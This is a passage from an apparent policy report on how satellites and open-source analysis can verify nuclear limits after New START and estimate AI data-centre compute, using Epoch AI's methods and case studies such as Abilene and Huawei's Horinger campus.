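Washington's stated reason was that Iran could use the pictures to target American forces. That concern is serious but doesn't fully explain an indefinite ban. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and guessed that the reason for the indefinite ban was embarrassment. In the first days of the war, news organisations used satellite images to show damage to American bases and to suggest that the United States had probably hit a school, killing 175 people. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies. Iran has its own sources, and reportedly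 gets imagery from China and targeting data from Russia.

The restrictions made outside monitoring worse but didn't stop it. Washington Post reporters compared images published by Iran with older Planet images and with pictures from a European science satellite that were sharp enough to use. They found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. With new Planet images, they could have measured the damage more precisely and been more certain that the Iranian images were genuine.

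These restrictions matter for arms control, even though they covered a war zone and would hardly have affected an analyst counting silos in China. Governments most need trustworthy images in a crisis, which is also when the companies' home government is most likely to intervene. Because American companies sell so much of the imagery that outsiders use, the US government can limit what the public sees of its own forces more easily than China or Russia can. Other governments might reasonably hesitate to rely on American commercial images to check American promises.

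Treaty rights can also fail. Russia restricted flights for years and then left. But when Russia refused a flight in 2019, the other members could cite a specific obligation and raise the matter in a standing commission. Planet made no comparable promise to the governments and researchers who depended on it.

### How governments control imagery companies

The American government can order American satellite companies to withhold images on national security grounds, though it has never formally done so. Since 1992, every American operator of imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the licence gives the government this power, known in the industry as shutter control. According to CJR, the constitutional protection of the press offers little basis for challenging such an order, because the order applies to a satellite company and not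 to a publisher.

In 2020 the government changed the rules to narrow this power. It recognised that foreign satellites could produce much of the same imagery, and promised that any restriction would cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. Compliance with the 2026 requests was voluntary, so the government probably didn't have to meet that standard.

Companies have commercial reasons to agree to a voluntary request. Defence and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and grew by more than 50 per cent last year. The government can also buy the images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

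Other governments also make arrangements with satellite companies. Ukraine announced in May 2024 that it had signed a memorandum with several unnamed companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory.

Competition weakens all these controls. In *Growth of commercial satellite imagery analysis raises ethical challenges*, Puccioni and Ashdown count five commercial high-resolution satellites in 2010 and nearly 50 in 2019, operated from eight countries. During the 2026 blackout, journalists bought images from the European company Airbus for prices in the low hundreds of dollars each and used free radar images from European public satellites. No single government can now cut off everyone's access to satellite images. But few of the alternatives offer Planet's daily coverage, and analysts can't identify what changed at a site without an earlier image of it.

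### Hiding from satellites

The watched country can also limit what outsiders see, as India did before its nuclear tests of May 1998. In 1995 American satellites had detected preparations at the Pokhran test site, and American diplomats used the evidence to press India to stop. In doing so, they gave Indian officials an idea of what had revealed the preparations. In 1998 the teams at Pokhran did much of their work at night and put equipment back in its usual place before satellites passed overhead. American intelligence gave no warning of the first explosions.

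The satellites that watched Pokhran belonged to the US government, but publishing commercial images can also teach states what to hide. In 2013 Western media used satellite images to report that hot water was flowing from a reactor at Yongbyon, in North Korea, a sign that the reactor was probably making plutonium. North Korea then tried to conceal the cooling line. Puccioni and Ashdown note that analysts may lose a useful source of evidence by publishing what they learn from it.

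Supporters of Open Skies argued that aircraft were harder to evade than satellites. A country could know three or four days ahead when a satellite would pass, but it learned a treaty flight's route only about 24 hours before take-off, and the aircraft could double back. This argument was stronger when there were few satellites. Frequent satellite passes now leave less time to hide things outdoors, but they do not reveal what is under a roof or in a tunnel, and a small AI data centre could be hidden in either.

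A promise of non-interference can forbid such concealment, but the last one between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons lapsed with New START.

### Trust in independent analysts

Governments must also decide whether to believe the people who interpret the images. Military analysts train for months, and a second person normally checks their work before anyone else sees it. Puccioni and Ashdown found much weaker standards outside government, where many analysts have no formal training, few people are qualified to review their work, and competing organisations don't always cooperate. Editors often can't tell a good interpretation from a poor one.

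Governments can exploit images without an agreed origin. In July 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry presented satellite images that appeared to show Ukrainian missile launchers within range that day. The investigative group Bellingcat concluded that the images were older and digitally altered. The case shows that independent analysts can expose deception, but also why the allies valued photographs with an agreed origin.

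Official sources are not always more reliable. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, the government at first said two reactors at Fukushima were damaged, but an analyst at the defence publisher Jane's saw from a commercial image that the damage was more extensive.

Most independent analysts work in a few mostly Western countries, which can affect how they read images as well as which countries they watch. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes a common assumption that whatever a state hides must be threatening. Analysts start from a government's suspicion, find something ambiguous in an image and publish it, and the resulting demands for an investigation lead to more suspicion. The workshop's organisers warn that countries with little power may see this as pressure from powerful ones and trust the monitoring less.

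Open Skies reduced this problem but didn't remove it. A country without an aircraft could join another member's flight, and the observed country received the same pictures as its observers. A research group that publishes its evidence provides some of the same access, but the countries it studies have no say in its targets or methods.

### Experiments on partial remedies

People who think a partial remedy has dealt with a problem may lose interest in a stronger one. Psychologists and political scientists call this crowding out and have tested it in survey experiments. The main experiments concern climate policy and environmental regulation, not monitoring or treaties, so they are only indirect evidence of how people might react to a satellite programme.

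Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments on support for a carbon tax. Some participants considered only the tax, while others also considered a cheap "nudge" that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. Participants who knew about the nudge supported the tax less. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with people involved in making policy. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

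Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked a randomly chosen group of them to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima disaster. That group was then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) come closest to testing governments. They asked voters, activists and government officials about environmental problems that companies had promised to reduce voluntarily. Modest promises made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part.

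Other researchers have found little crowding out, or the reverse. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) concluded that drawing attention to people's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some of their more than 650 participants in Germany about a technology that might cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants spent more on offsetting carbon emissions than the others did, perhaps because the technology made climate change seem more serious. A satellite image of a new missile field could weaken support for a treaty by reassuring people that someone is watching, or strengthen it by alarming them.

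### From voters to governments

Governments will probably behave differently from people answering a survey. Arms control officials usually know what satellites can't show, and in the carbon tax experiments, telling participants that the nudge had only a small effect helped remove the crowding out. Officials are therefore less likely to overestimate satellites and give up inspections as a result. But they may have motives that survey participants lack, such as keeping foreign inspectors out of their own bases or saving money on old aircraft. A government might then cite satellites to justify a decision it had already made for other reasons.

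There is fairly good evidence that governments accept outside monitoring in place of inspections. Most of it comes from the Cold War, when American officials dropped their demand for inspections in SALT I because they trusted their satellites. The evidence that outside monitoring makes governments give up agreements altogether is much weaker. It rests mainly on the Open Skies Treaty, but the argument that other monitoring had made that treaty redundant was secondary, was based largely on secret satellites, and persuaded none of the allies to leave.

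## Can remote monitoring sustain nuclear limits now that New START has expired?

Satellites could probably reveal a large build-up beyond New START's limits, and two recent proposals would help them reveal smaller ones. But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so its limits no longer bind the United States or Russia, and by early December the two countries had not begun to negotiate new limits. They disagree mainly about whether China must take part, and better monitoring can't settle that.

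### What ended on 5 February 2026

The expiry removed New START's three ceilings, including the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Neither side now has to send the other data twice a year or report when weapons move or change status, and each has lost the right to conduct up to 18 inspections a year. The expiry also ended the promise not to interfere with national technical means (NTM) and the commission where the two sides discussed disputes.

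When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that the Americans "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities" (Morić and Korda 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*). Both sides still promised to respect the treaty's limits, but much of the rest was no longer carried out.

The next three years were an unplanned test of monitoring without cooperation. The State Department concluded that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials based these judgments on national technical means, without inspections. They could therefore rule out a big violation but not a small one. They also had fairly recent declarations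 and inspection records to compare with what they saw, but those records become less useful every year.

Small violations are hard to see because neither country needs to build anything new to add warheads. The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. Loading those fully would double the number of warheads to about 800 without changing the number of missiles or silos. The Federation estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Satellites are best at counting launchers, so they help least with detecting warheads added to existing missiles, which is now the easiest way to expand.

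### What Washington and Moscow have said since

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no answer before the treaty expired. On the day it expired, Axios reported overnight talks about continuing to observe the limits, though neither president had approved anything. Two days later, the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

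Any such deal would have run out in August. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that by then Washington had declined a dialogue and wanted a better agreement that included China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) also reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

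Russian officials have sent mixed messages about arms control talks. In June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw American signals about two-way talks but that no dialogue was under way (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). He wanted Washington to change its policy towards Russia first. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

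On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026). Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still rejects three-way reductions. The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, though he thought the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026).

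Inspections were probably not the main obstacle to accepting Putin's offer, since it involved none. Washington may have disliked the lack of any verification, in which case a plan for remote checks would have made the offer more attractive, but American officials have talked mostly about China.

### How cooperative technical means would work

Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, designed their proposal on the assumption that Russia won't admit inspectors. The two governments would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and promise again not to interfere with each other's monitoring. They would also go beyond non-interference by making their weapons easier for each other's satellites to see, which Morić and Korda call cooperative technical means.

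The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal political deal, which would not need ratification. The precedent is SALT II, which never entered into force, although the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its main limits for years.

Counting launchers is the easiest part of remote monitoring. The United States dug a shaft about 24 metres deep for one of its Minuteman silos, which left roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside it. Bombers, submarines and mobile launchers come from a few well-known assembly halls. Morić and Korda suggest painting codes on bombers and mobile launchers that satellites could read. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would track the aircraft at a base, and software would count and classify them. Sharper optical satellites would then read the codes in good weather. Where a code would reveal too much, Russia could put simpler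 marks on its mobile launchers and remove them before a patrol, so that the marks wouldn't help anyone find the launchers.

To check whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting side would choose the silo and a time, and the host would open the door as satellites passed. Commercial images may not be sharp enough for this. One picture of a submarine with open hatches showed details down to about 30 centimetres, but Morić and Korda couldn't tell whether five bumps in it were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites take sharper images. A classified picture of an Iranian launch site that Trump posted in 2019 showed that American satellites could resolve about 10 centimetres. The host could also help by lighting the shaft, painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour, or placing a radar reflector in an empty silo.

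Between these openings, satellites would watch for missiles being loaded. Loading Russia's SS-18 requires heavy vehicles and takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than that.

Counting warheads would take more cooperation. A missile carries its warheads in re-entry vehicles, cone-shaped shells that protect them as they fall back through the atmosphere. The host would uncover the front of a missile that the other side had chosen and briefly leave the re-entry vehicles in view so that observers could count them from above. Alternatively, the two sides could assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, much as New START counted one warhead for each bomber.

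### What a display cannot settle

Suppose a host displays a missile with four re-entry vehicles and says that three hold warheads and one is a decoy. New START's inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that the declared decoy was not nuclear. A satellite can't do this from hundreds of kilometres away, so its image shows only that the missile carries no more than four warheads. The two sides could end the dispute by agreeing to count every re-entry vehicle as a warhead, but the host would then use up part of its warhead limit on decoys.

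The display also covers only one missile, so if the host had added warheads to a few others, observers would need many displays to have a good chance of detecting it. A host might place an inflatable object or a covering inside a silo to make it look loaded or empty.

Warheads in storage are even harder to monitor. New START did not limit them or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 and the United States about 200. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the roads to storage sites. A truck would shift the chains, and radar satellites could detect the change. The host country could also put concrete blocks in front of the bunkers, so that removing anything would require heavy equipment. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would probably miss the movement of a few weapons. Their plan for storage sites would still require some inspections,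 because it begins with inspectors visiting places that the host country has declared free of nuclear weapons.

Korda does not present the plan as an equal replacement for inspections. *The Aftermath*, which he co-wrote, calls on-site inspections and formal data exchange "preferable". He and Morić describe their arrangement as interim and hope inspectors will return when politics allows. At one point, though, they write that satellites could provide the same transparency as New START if all parties cooperated. That claim is too strong for warheads, since they accept that satellites can't tell a warhead from a decoy.

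### How one state could prove its own restraint

Cooperative technical means still require two willing governments. Patton and Podvig designed demonstrative verification for a state that has no partner. The state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for proving that it is keeping the promise, and lets anyone check the result.

In their main example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It has to show that the other 200 are empty without revealing where they all are. The procedure is as follows:

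1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret numbered list of 200 empty silos and adds a random number to each entry. A standard formula called a hash function then turns each entry into a string of characters. Anyone who has the entry can reproduce the string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the entry. The state publishes the 200 strings, so it can't change the list later without being caught.
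3. On the day before a demonstration, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. Patton and Podvig suggest one run by the University of Chile, which draws on earthquake readings, among other things. The state reveals both entries, and anyone can check them against the published strings.
4. The same random source then picks one of the two silos, and the state opens it the next day.

The last step may not require a clear view into the shaft. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, so a state would be very unlikely to leave a loaded silo open to the weather for long. The state could also film the opening live and paint a pattern beside the silo, which a satellite could photograph a week later to confirm the location. Patton and Podvig have outlined a field test, ideally in one of the 50 American silos that hold no missile.

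A notice period shorter than one day would be safer. Patton and Podvig think a day is too short for the state to remove a missile from the chosen silo, but they estimate that taking off the warheads would take several hours and removing the missile several more. A well-prepared crew might manage both in a day, though satellites would have a good chance of seeing the work.

The strings in the printed example are also only eight characters long. After about four billion attempts, which a modern computer can make quickly, a cheating state could find a different silo and random number that produced the same string. It could then reveal whichever silo suited it. In real use, the state would have to publish the full strings.

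### What ten random checks would reveal

Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty, but 20 of them hold missiles. Each demonstration opens one silo, which the random draw selects from the whole list, so it has an 80 per cent chance of missing the missiles. The chance that $n$ demonstrations expose at least one full silo is

$$1-0.8^n$$

For ten demonstrations this is about 89 per cent. In practice the state would probably refuse to open the silo, but refusing after a public promise and a public draw would be almost as damaging as revealing a missile.

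Patton and Podvig propose a demonstration every six months, so ten would take five years. The table gives the chance of exposure for different amounts of cheating.

| Full silos among 100 declared empty | After one year (2 checks) | After five years (10 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 89% |
| 50 | 75% | More than 99% |

The procedure is therefore good at exposing a large violation eventually, but much worse at exposing one in time for other governments to respond. More frequent checks would help, but they would also disclose more about the state's forces. A decade of demonstrations could disclose as many as 40 empty silos, because the state has to name two silos each time. Patton and Podvig put the figure at only 20.

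A state that cheated carefully could also avoid listing any full silos. It has 80 empty ones, so it could list 20 of them twice to fill the 100 entries, and every silo it opened would be empty. Patton and Podvig have the state reveal two entries at each demonstration partly to catch such duplicates, but they acknowledge that the chance of catching one is small. With these numbers, it is about 0.4 per cent per draw, or 4 per cent over ten draws if the state makes a new list each time. If the state had to keep one list for all ten, observers could compare every entry revealed, and the chance would rise to about a half, but the state would find it harder to move missiles between silos.

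So the 89 per cent figure holds only if the state puts full silos on its list. If the state repeats empty silos instead, the procedure would need a better safeguard, or observers would have to rely on satellites to see the extra missiles arriving.

### Who must agree, and what they give away

| | Cooperative technical means | Demonstrative verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must consent** | Both governments | Only the state making the promise |
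| **Who chooses what to check** | The other side | A public random draw |
| **What the watched state reveals** | Numbers and locations of its weapons, plus selected silos and re-entry vehicles | The locations of all its silos, and two empty silos each time |
| **What observers can check** | Launchers, missiles and a maximum number of warheads | A maximum number of missiles in silos |
| **Who can judge the result** | Mainly the two governments | Anyone who can obtain the images |

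In Coe and Vaynman's terms, cooperative technical means would be a cautious form of open deal. The watched state would help more than in an ordinary closed deal but reveal less than inspectors might learn on a base. This could make an agreement possible where outside monitoring is slightly too weak and inspections are too revealing. Third countries might also see the displays, although Morić and Korda would keep the exact times secret and the displays short.

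It also offers the more direct route to a treaty. The governments would already share numbers, definitions and a body for resolving disputes, and could add inspections later. They might instead decide that the satellites were good enough and never add inspections. Satellites would then have become a substitute for inspections, but this might do little harm at present because Russia is refusing inspectors anyway.

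A state can start demonstrative verification without a negotiation, but it can also stop whenever it likes, and doing it commits no other state to anything. China could use it to show that most of its new silos were empty, if that is still true, while revealing only an upper limit on its missiles. If the procedure worked, negotiators could later copy it into a treaty. Patton and Podvig themselves say demonstrative verification can't replace treaty verification.

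A rival might also ignore the demonstration. In January 2019, during the dispute over the INF Treaty, Russia showed the disputed missile to foreign military attachés but didn't persuade Washington. A random draw answers one common objection to such displays by preventing the state from choosing a convenient silo. Observers would still need images from several countries' satellites, since American companies have withheld pictures at Washington's request.

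### The critics' case for inspections

Members of the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that extending New START had been naive because Russia "cannot be trusted". They said that agreements nobody can enforce "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". The State Department's suspicion that Russia slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 gives this argument some support.

The critics have a good point about unequal openness. If both sides promised to keep to 1,550 warheads without inspections, Moscow could probably verify American compliance more easily than Washington could verify Russian compliance, because the United States publishes much more about its forces. Before relations worsened, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads had planned to keep New START's checks in a successor treaty and add more intrusive ones, whereas relying on remote monitoring would mean less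 intrusive checks.

But inspections also checked only a sample of the weapons. New START allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and inspectors at a missile base could count the warheads on only one missile per visit. Morić and Korda note that inspectors rarely uncovered violations directly. Satellite checks would disturb a base less than visits do, so the two sides might agree to many more of them, which would partly make up for the weaker evidence from each.

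Inspections don't enforce limits either. They may reveal a violation, but a government still has to decide how to respond, and Russia was able to end inspections by suspending its participation in New START. If the critics' main objection is that Russia would ignore its promises even after being caught, that objection also applies to treaties with inspections.

The value of an imperfect limit also depends on the alternative. If Russia exceeded 1,550 by a few dozen warheads under a remotely monitored limit, the United States might not notice. With no limit, Russia could add the 600 to 700 warheads that its missiles have room for without breaking any promise. The critics might reply that an unverified limit would hold back only the United States. That would be a serious risk if Russia could hide an expansion of that size. American intelligence was confident enough to rule out such an expansion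 in 2024, but it may become less confident as its last inspection records age. The Federation of American Scientists also reports funding cuts at the State Department, the nuclear weapons agency's nonproliferation office and the office that coordinates American intelligence, which would leave fewer people to check.

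## What can open-source monitoring establish about AI development?

Analysts working from public sources can find many of the world's largest AI data centres, follow their construction and estimate their power capacity fairly well. They usually have to infer which chips are inside, and they can rarely tell what the chips are used for.

Companies train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Computing capacity, or compute, therefore leaves clearer physical traces than any other part of AI development. In November 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched a public database of data centres that house these chips.

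### Finding a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. Sometimes the lead names only a county. For example, when they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

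A data centre can look like a warehouse, but analysts can usually identify it by its combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, though its cables are still visible.

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent but coarse. They are detailed enough to show when the land was cleared and when a roof was completed. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

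They also look for permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, so the total capacity is a rough estimate of that demand. This works less well for the largest AI sites, where backup capacity is increasingly below peak demand.

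### From fans to chips

Servers turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows how much power they can use. Epoch built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The researchers then calculate

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

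IT power is the power that the servers and their network equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The whole facility needs more than the IT power because cooling also uses electricity. To estimate the total, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence.

In a test on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from the building's seven cooling towers. A permit gave the flow of water through the towers, which converts to a capacity of about 212 MW.

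Other estimates are less exact. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch had adjusted it using the same reference figures after larger errors early on. Epoch's broader analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much bigger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

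Two more formulas convert power into compute:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server and network overhead}}$$

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

The number at the bottom is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. When a company hasn't disclosed which chips it uses, the researchers assume that a new building holds the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. This part of the estimate relies on sales data, so a sharper photograph wouldn't improve it.

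### Abilene, step by step

OpenAI uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, whose chips belong to Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the site has eight buildings. Epoch has six estimates of each building's facility power, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The table shows the calculation from one building to the whole site.

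| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Facility power of one building | 147 MW |
| IT power of one building (divide by 1.4) | 105 MW |
| IT power of eight buildings | 840 MW |
| Chips, at about 2 kilowatts of IT power each | about 420,000 |
| H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per chip | about 1.05 million |

The site's entry in the database, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists 824 MW and 1.019 million H100-equivalents. It identifies the chips as Nvidia's B200 and B300, each of which Epoch rates at about 2.5 H100s. Together, these figures imply the 2 kilowatts per chip used in the table.

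The published total would fall to about 0.96 million H100-equivalents if the lowest of the six power estimates were right, and rise to about 1.3 million if the highest were. Abilene is also unusually well documented, with company disclosures, regulatory filings and drone footage.

Forecasts are less reliable than observations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, now owned by SpaceX, would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. Epoch AI's later *Colossus 2* timeline shows 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in June, so the site probably passed the mark a few months late. Epoch AI's forecast of the site's computing capacity was more accurate, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents for 2026 compared with its current estimate of 1.475 million.

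### How much of the world the database covers

At launch the database held 13 sites, all in the United States. They had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, which Epoch put at about 15 per cent. Coverage has since grown quickly:

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of global AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 27% |
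| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The July figures come from Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), and the September figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest share has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Researchers have to estimate both the compute at known sites and the total number of chips in the world, so they don't know precisely how much they are missing.

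Some of the missing compute is in places that Epoch mostly leaves out, such as data centres that opened before 2024. Much of the rest is probably in centres below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage.

Coverage is also uneven between countries. In September only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch's data, attributes this imbalance to what researchers can verify from open sources and warns against reading the data as a map of where compute is. An American–Chinese agreement would need roughly equal knowledge of both countries, but the public record is far better for the United States.

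### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is Epoch's most detailed published study of a Chinese site. It uses satellite images and public documents to estimate how much AI compute there is at a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere have dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 MW of IT power.

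Small details in satellite images suggested that three of the four buildings were operating. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Cars were parked outside one building. For the fourth building, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government announcement that it had passed a completion procedure in September, and allows three more months for installing servers.

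The images did not show the chips, but Huawei's documents indicated servers designed for large AI models. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened. They estimated a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

Horinger's estimated compute is about 7 per cent of the original figure for Colossus 2, or 5 to 6 per cent of Epoch's latest figure. Even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have only about 13 per cent of the original figure. It is therefore safe to conclude that Horinger is much smaller, although the estimate could be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

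Epoch assumes that the racks are about 76 per cent full, based on the reported rate for the whole Horinger district rather than on satellite imagery. The database therefore lists only 170 MW for the three operating buildings. If Huawei had filled every rack in them, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

Horinger shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about a Chinese site without official access. They could follow the work from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land, to the first building's opening about 20 months later. But this site was a fairly easy test, because construction started with an official ceremony and neither Huawei nor the local government kept the campus secret. The study doesn't show how well analysts would find a site that China wanted to hide.

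Estimates for China as a whole are much less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* infers a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents from demand for AI services and training. Allowing for chips in reserve or not yet running raises the figure to 2.8 million, five times as much.

### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images can also help check what a company says about its construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide by a trained image analyst who had also worked on Epoch's database. One of its two cases is a data centre that Khazna is developing in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced that work had begun, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month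 shows unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", though the analyst suspects that the announcement was optimistic.

The other case is the first Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. According to the guide, xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

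This is a small example of open-source verification. A public authority had set a limit on something visible, so a photograph could show a breach. Someone hired an aeroplane to take the first photographs, and arranging such a flight over Inner Mongolia would be much harder.

The guide says that images alone are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes outside except the number of parked cars. It also says that analysts probably can't reliably find data centres from scratch, since many look like other large industrial buildings. Epoch has sometimes come across new sites while studying known ones, but mostly in areas where it already expected them.

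Images taken during construction can reveal more than later ones because, before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of servers will stand. Analysts need to find the site early to get this evidence.

### What stays out of sight

Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on the type of chip. If Horinger's 170 MW supplied Nvidia chips like those in Abilene, the three buildings would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. There is no evidence that it does, but the buildings would look the same from above. Even a correct total describes only peak arithmetic speed, and how well a chip serves users also depends on other factors, such as memory speed.

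Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions (inference). Analysts sometimes don't know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user of that site but marks this as speculative. Three companies, including Anthropic, share Colossus 2, and such arrangements are often secret.

Public information about how a data center is used usually comes from human sources. In September 2026, for example, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek would use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train models there. Even if that is true, DeepSeek could later train models there without altering the building.

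Developers can also divide a training run between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. At 2 kilowatts per chip, each cluster would need about 10 MW and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Epoch expects to miss many sites below 100 MW. Twenty such clusters would have roughly as many chips as Horinger's three operating buildings, but people looking for a giant campus would not notice them.

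Some large sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch thinks designs like this will become less practical as chips need more power in the same space. A government determined to hide a data centre could put it underground or under water.

An agreement would give countries more reason to hide AI development. Companies now build openly because few rules limit the size of a training run, and some want investors to see how much they are building. Scher and Thiergart expect that if governments banned large runs, anyone trying to evade the ban would spread the work out and conceal it. Monitoring under a strict agreement would therefore probably be less accurate than Epoch's is today.

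Satellite images can't show improvements in algorithms. These improvements let developers get the same result from less compute, so a limit on compute becomes less restrictive over time. If they halved the compute needed for a given model every year, then after two years a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents could do what would have required 324,000 at the start.

### Where public sources fit in verification plans

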